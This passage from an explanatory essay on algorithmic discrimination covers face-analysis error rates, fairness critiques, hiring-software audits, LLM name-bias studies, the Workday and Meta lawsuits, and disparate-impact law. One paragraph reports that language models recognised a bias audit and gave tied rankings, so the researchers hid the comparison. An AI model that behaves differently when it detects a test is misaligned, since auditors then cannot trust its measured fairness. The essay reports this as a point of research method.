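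|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 20.8% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Lighter | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| All | 10.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

A company that checked only its program's overall accuracy would have found a 6.3% error rate. Checking by sex would have revealed a rate of 10.7% for women, and checking by skin type a rate of 12.9% for darker faces. The company would have had to check sex and skin type together to find that the program was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. The other two programs were wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

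The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw had described this kind of blind spot in 1989 and called the overlap of race and sex discrimination intersectionality. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, though those women were white, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. Noble made a similar argument about searches for "black girls", and *Gender Shades* supplied the kind of systematic comparison that her book lacked. The two works came out in the same month, so neither could have influenced the other's conclusions much.

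Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The companies were not chosen at random, but the contrast is good evidence that public criticism led the first three to improve, and their improvement shows that the problem could be fixed.

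### Should fairness researchers fix the system or question it?

*Gender Shades* became a model for researchers on one side of the field, who measure an unequal outcome, publish it and ask for a correction. Researchers on the other side ask who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether they should use it at all.

Two books that followed O'Neil's belong mostly to the second side. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes public services for poor Americans. Indiana, for example, automated its welfare applications and treated missing paperwork as a refusal to cooperate. Over three years it denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin builds on Noble's work. She uses the phrase "New Jim Code" for technology that repeats old racial inequalities while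 appearing more objective than the people it replaces.

Some of the criticism came from people who had helped to create the field, including Sorelle Friedler, who had studied feedback loops in policing, and Selbst. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), they and three colleagues argue that computer scientists often define the system too narrowly. For example, a risk score might flag 30% of both Black and white defendants, so an audit of the score alone would find no disparity. But if judges jail 80% of the flagged Black defendants and only 50% of the flagged white ones, then 24% of all Black defendants go to jail because of a flag, compared with 15% of white defendants.

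In *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), Anna Lauren Hoffmann objects more broadly that fairness research copied the weaknesses of discrimination law. She argues that researchers look for a culprit or a faulty part, consider one trait at a time, and focus mainly on things that can be handed out, such as jobs and loans. This approach leaves little room for the harm Noble described, since a degrading page of search results does not deny anyone a job.

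Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin turned the objection into satire the same year. They described an algorithm that selects old people to be turned into food, then made it fair, accountable and transparent to show that equalising its selection rates does not make it acceptable.

Some real cases pose the same difficulty. If a for-profit college leaves its students with debts and poor prospects, showing its ads to more white users spreads the harm without reducing it. Better face analysis spares Black women from errors, but it may also help the police watch Black neighbourhoods.

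But the structural critics need measurements too. Eubanks's account of Indiana is more persuasive because she reports how many applications the state refused, and Microsoft might not have fixed its program if no one had published its error rate. People who want to abolish a system usually have to show first what it does, even though counting cannot settle whether the system should exist.

### Can software make discrimination easier to prove?

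By contrast, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms could help the victims of discrimination. They start from the difficulty of proving what a human decision-maker was thinking. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had run the résumé experiment with Bertrand, and the experiment could not prove that any particular recruiter had rejected an applicant named Lakisha because of her name.

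A recruiter can always give a respectable reason for a decision, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't have the recruiter judge the same applicant again under a different name with no memory of the first time, but can run that test on software. If the company keeps the right records, the investigator can also see which outcome the company chose to predict, which features the software used and which examples it learned from. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that these checks work only if the law requires companies to keep such records and open them to inspection.

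But outsiders rarely get that access. Sweeney did not have it for the arrest ads, and neither did the Houston teachers or the defendants whom COMPAS scored. Barocas and Selbst's objection also still applies, because proving that software causes a disparity is only the first step in a lawsuit.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) supports both sides. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics prevented the company from editing or vetoing the research.

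Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio is 90%, comfortably above the four-fifths threshold, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Pooling can hide a problem, as in this invented example:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
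|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100% |
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 86% |

Bommasani and colleagues examined the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants and found that 17.6% had a ratio below 80% and a statistically significant gap. After a correction for multiple tests, 10.6% still did. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to positions with an adverse impact on them. These disparities arose even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The researchers did not test whether the games predict good work, which an employer would need to show in court. Also, 60% of applicants had no race on record.

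The researchers used the same records to test O'Neil's warning about scale. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics, more than if the decisions had been independent. The researchers then ran every applicant through every model, which nobody could do with human recruiters, and found that each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. But an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

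Software therefore made the disparities easier to find, as Kleinberg and colleagues had predicted, but only because the company agreed to share its data. The researchers' access ended in December 2025.

### Names and language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, have revived the oldest method in this field. Anyone can test a model thousands of times with résumés that differ only in the name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers.

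Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of profiles, one profile at a time, and answered yes or no for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was Black-identifying in one and white-identifying in the other.

Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. A test of whether chance could explain such a split gives

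(510 − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A value above 3.84 would already be significant at the 5% level. Newer models did not show this preference:

| Model | Released | Callback gap (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names | Yes |
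| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 0.16 in favour of Black names | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 in favour of Black names | No |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, two of them only weakly. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. A consistent preference for Black names would also be disparate treatment.

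A later experiment found even less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Their work also shows how an audit can mislead. When a model was asked to rank four applications that differed only in the name, it always rated them as tied, and it usually identified the request as a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In those rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any demographic difference did. Rewording the question at first appeared to hurt Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups had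 been attached to different applications, and correcting for this almost eliminated the gap.

A model's answers can also vary at random. Suppose a model gives a different answer 10% of the time when someone repeats the same question, and 11% of the time when the patient's name changes. Most of that 11% would be unrelated to the name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, accounted for this when they tested 17 models on medical cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference by race or sex after correction. Their estimates for strong painkillers were less precise, and the first part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

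Other studies do find bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. Comparing all Black names with all white names could miss that pattern, as *Gender Shades* would suggest. Evidence on caste in India is mixed. One study found that models shortlisted more applicants with dominant-caste names, while another found no significant effect.

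Bias may also show up in what a model writes. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts stayed much the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries. If a name makes some summaries more favourable and others less so, the average may not change, even though individual applicants gain or lose interviews.

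These audits suggest that crude discrimination by name has become rare in leading models, but they provide much less evidence about disparate impact. A model that treats applicants named Emily and Lakisha identically may still reject people with long commutes, and the pymetrics games produced racial gaps without using names. Young and Matthews also cite earlier evidence that models made racist decisions when only a person's dialect revealed their race.

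### Lawsuits over hiring and layoffs

The largest US case about hiring software concerns Workday, whose programs help employers sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system, sued in 2023. A year later Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed. That ruling could close part of the gap Barocas and Selbst found, because it would make the seller of the software legally responsible for its effects.

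In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to split up that group and to reject separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer configures the tools differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants.

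The first of these points matters less if Workday was the employers' agent. The second is stronger, since Bommasani and colleagues found that adverse impact varied widely between jobs. The third shows why records matter, because applicants can't tell from a rejection email whether software scored them. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reported that the judge is due to hear arguments about the class action in March 2027.

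In another lawsuit, 26 Meta employees alleged in July 2026 that the company had used AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmic rankings to help choose whom to lay off. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, reported that all 26 had taken protected leave, about half of them for pregnancy or to care for family. The employees' complaint is essentially about the target variable. An employee who works steadily but takes four months of leave will record a third less activity over the year, and a system that treats activity as performance will rank that person lower. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims have no merit.

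### The federal retreat and the laws that remain

While these cases were developing, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that many of them rely on. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines lowered the standard for employers. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, it also holds that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would serve the employer equally well. Barocas and Selbst had feared that accurate models would escape the law, but under the department's reading inaccurate models might escape it too, unless they were irrational.

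Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the FTC stopped bringing disparate impact cases, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already had (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The FTC's reasons were that these claims exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The health department issued a similar final rule, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines its effects on racial gaps in health.

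A victim of biased software can still sue under Title VII, but private plaintiffs lack an agency's power to demand a company's records before filing a case. States have filled some of the gap:

- New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish impact ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio.
- California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring and make employers keep the relevant data for four years.
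- Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including through ZIP codes as a proxy.
- Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

The New York law illustrates the limits of publishing a number. An audit can combine many positions, and the pymetrics study shows that a good overall ratio can hide bad ratios for individual positions. Enforcement has also been weak. City officials checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, but state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

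Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it the following year. President Trump singled it out in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that the law could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Makers of this software must examine their training data for bias, keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some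 high-risk decisions that affect them. It does not provide compensation for discrimination, so a rejected applicant would still have to bring a claim under national equality law.
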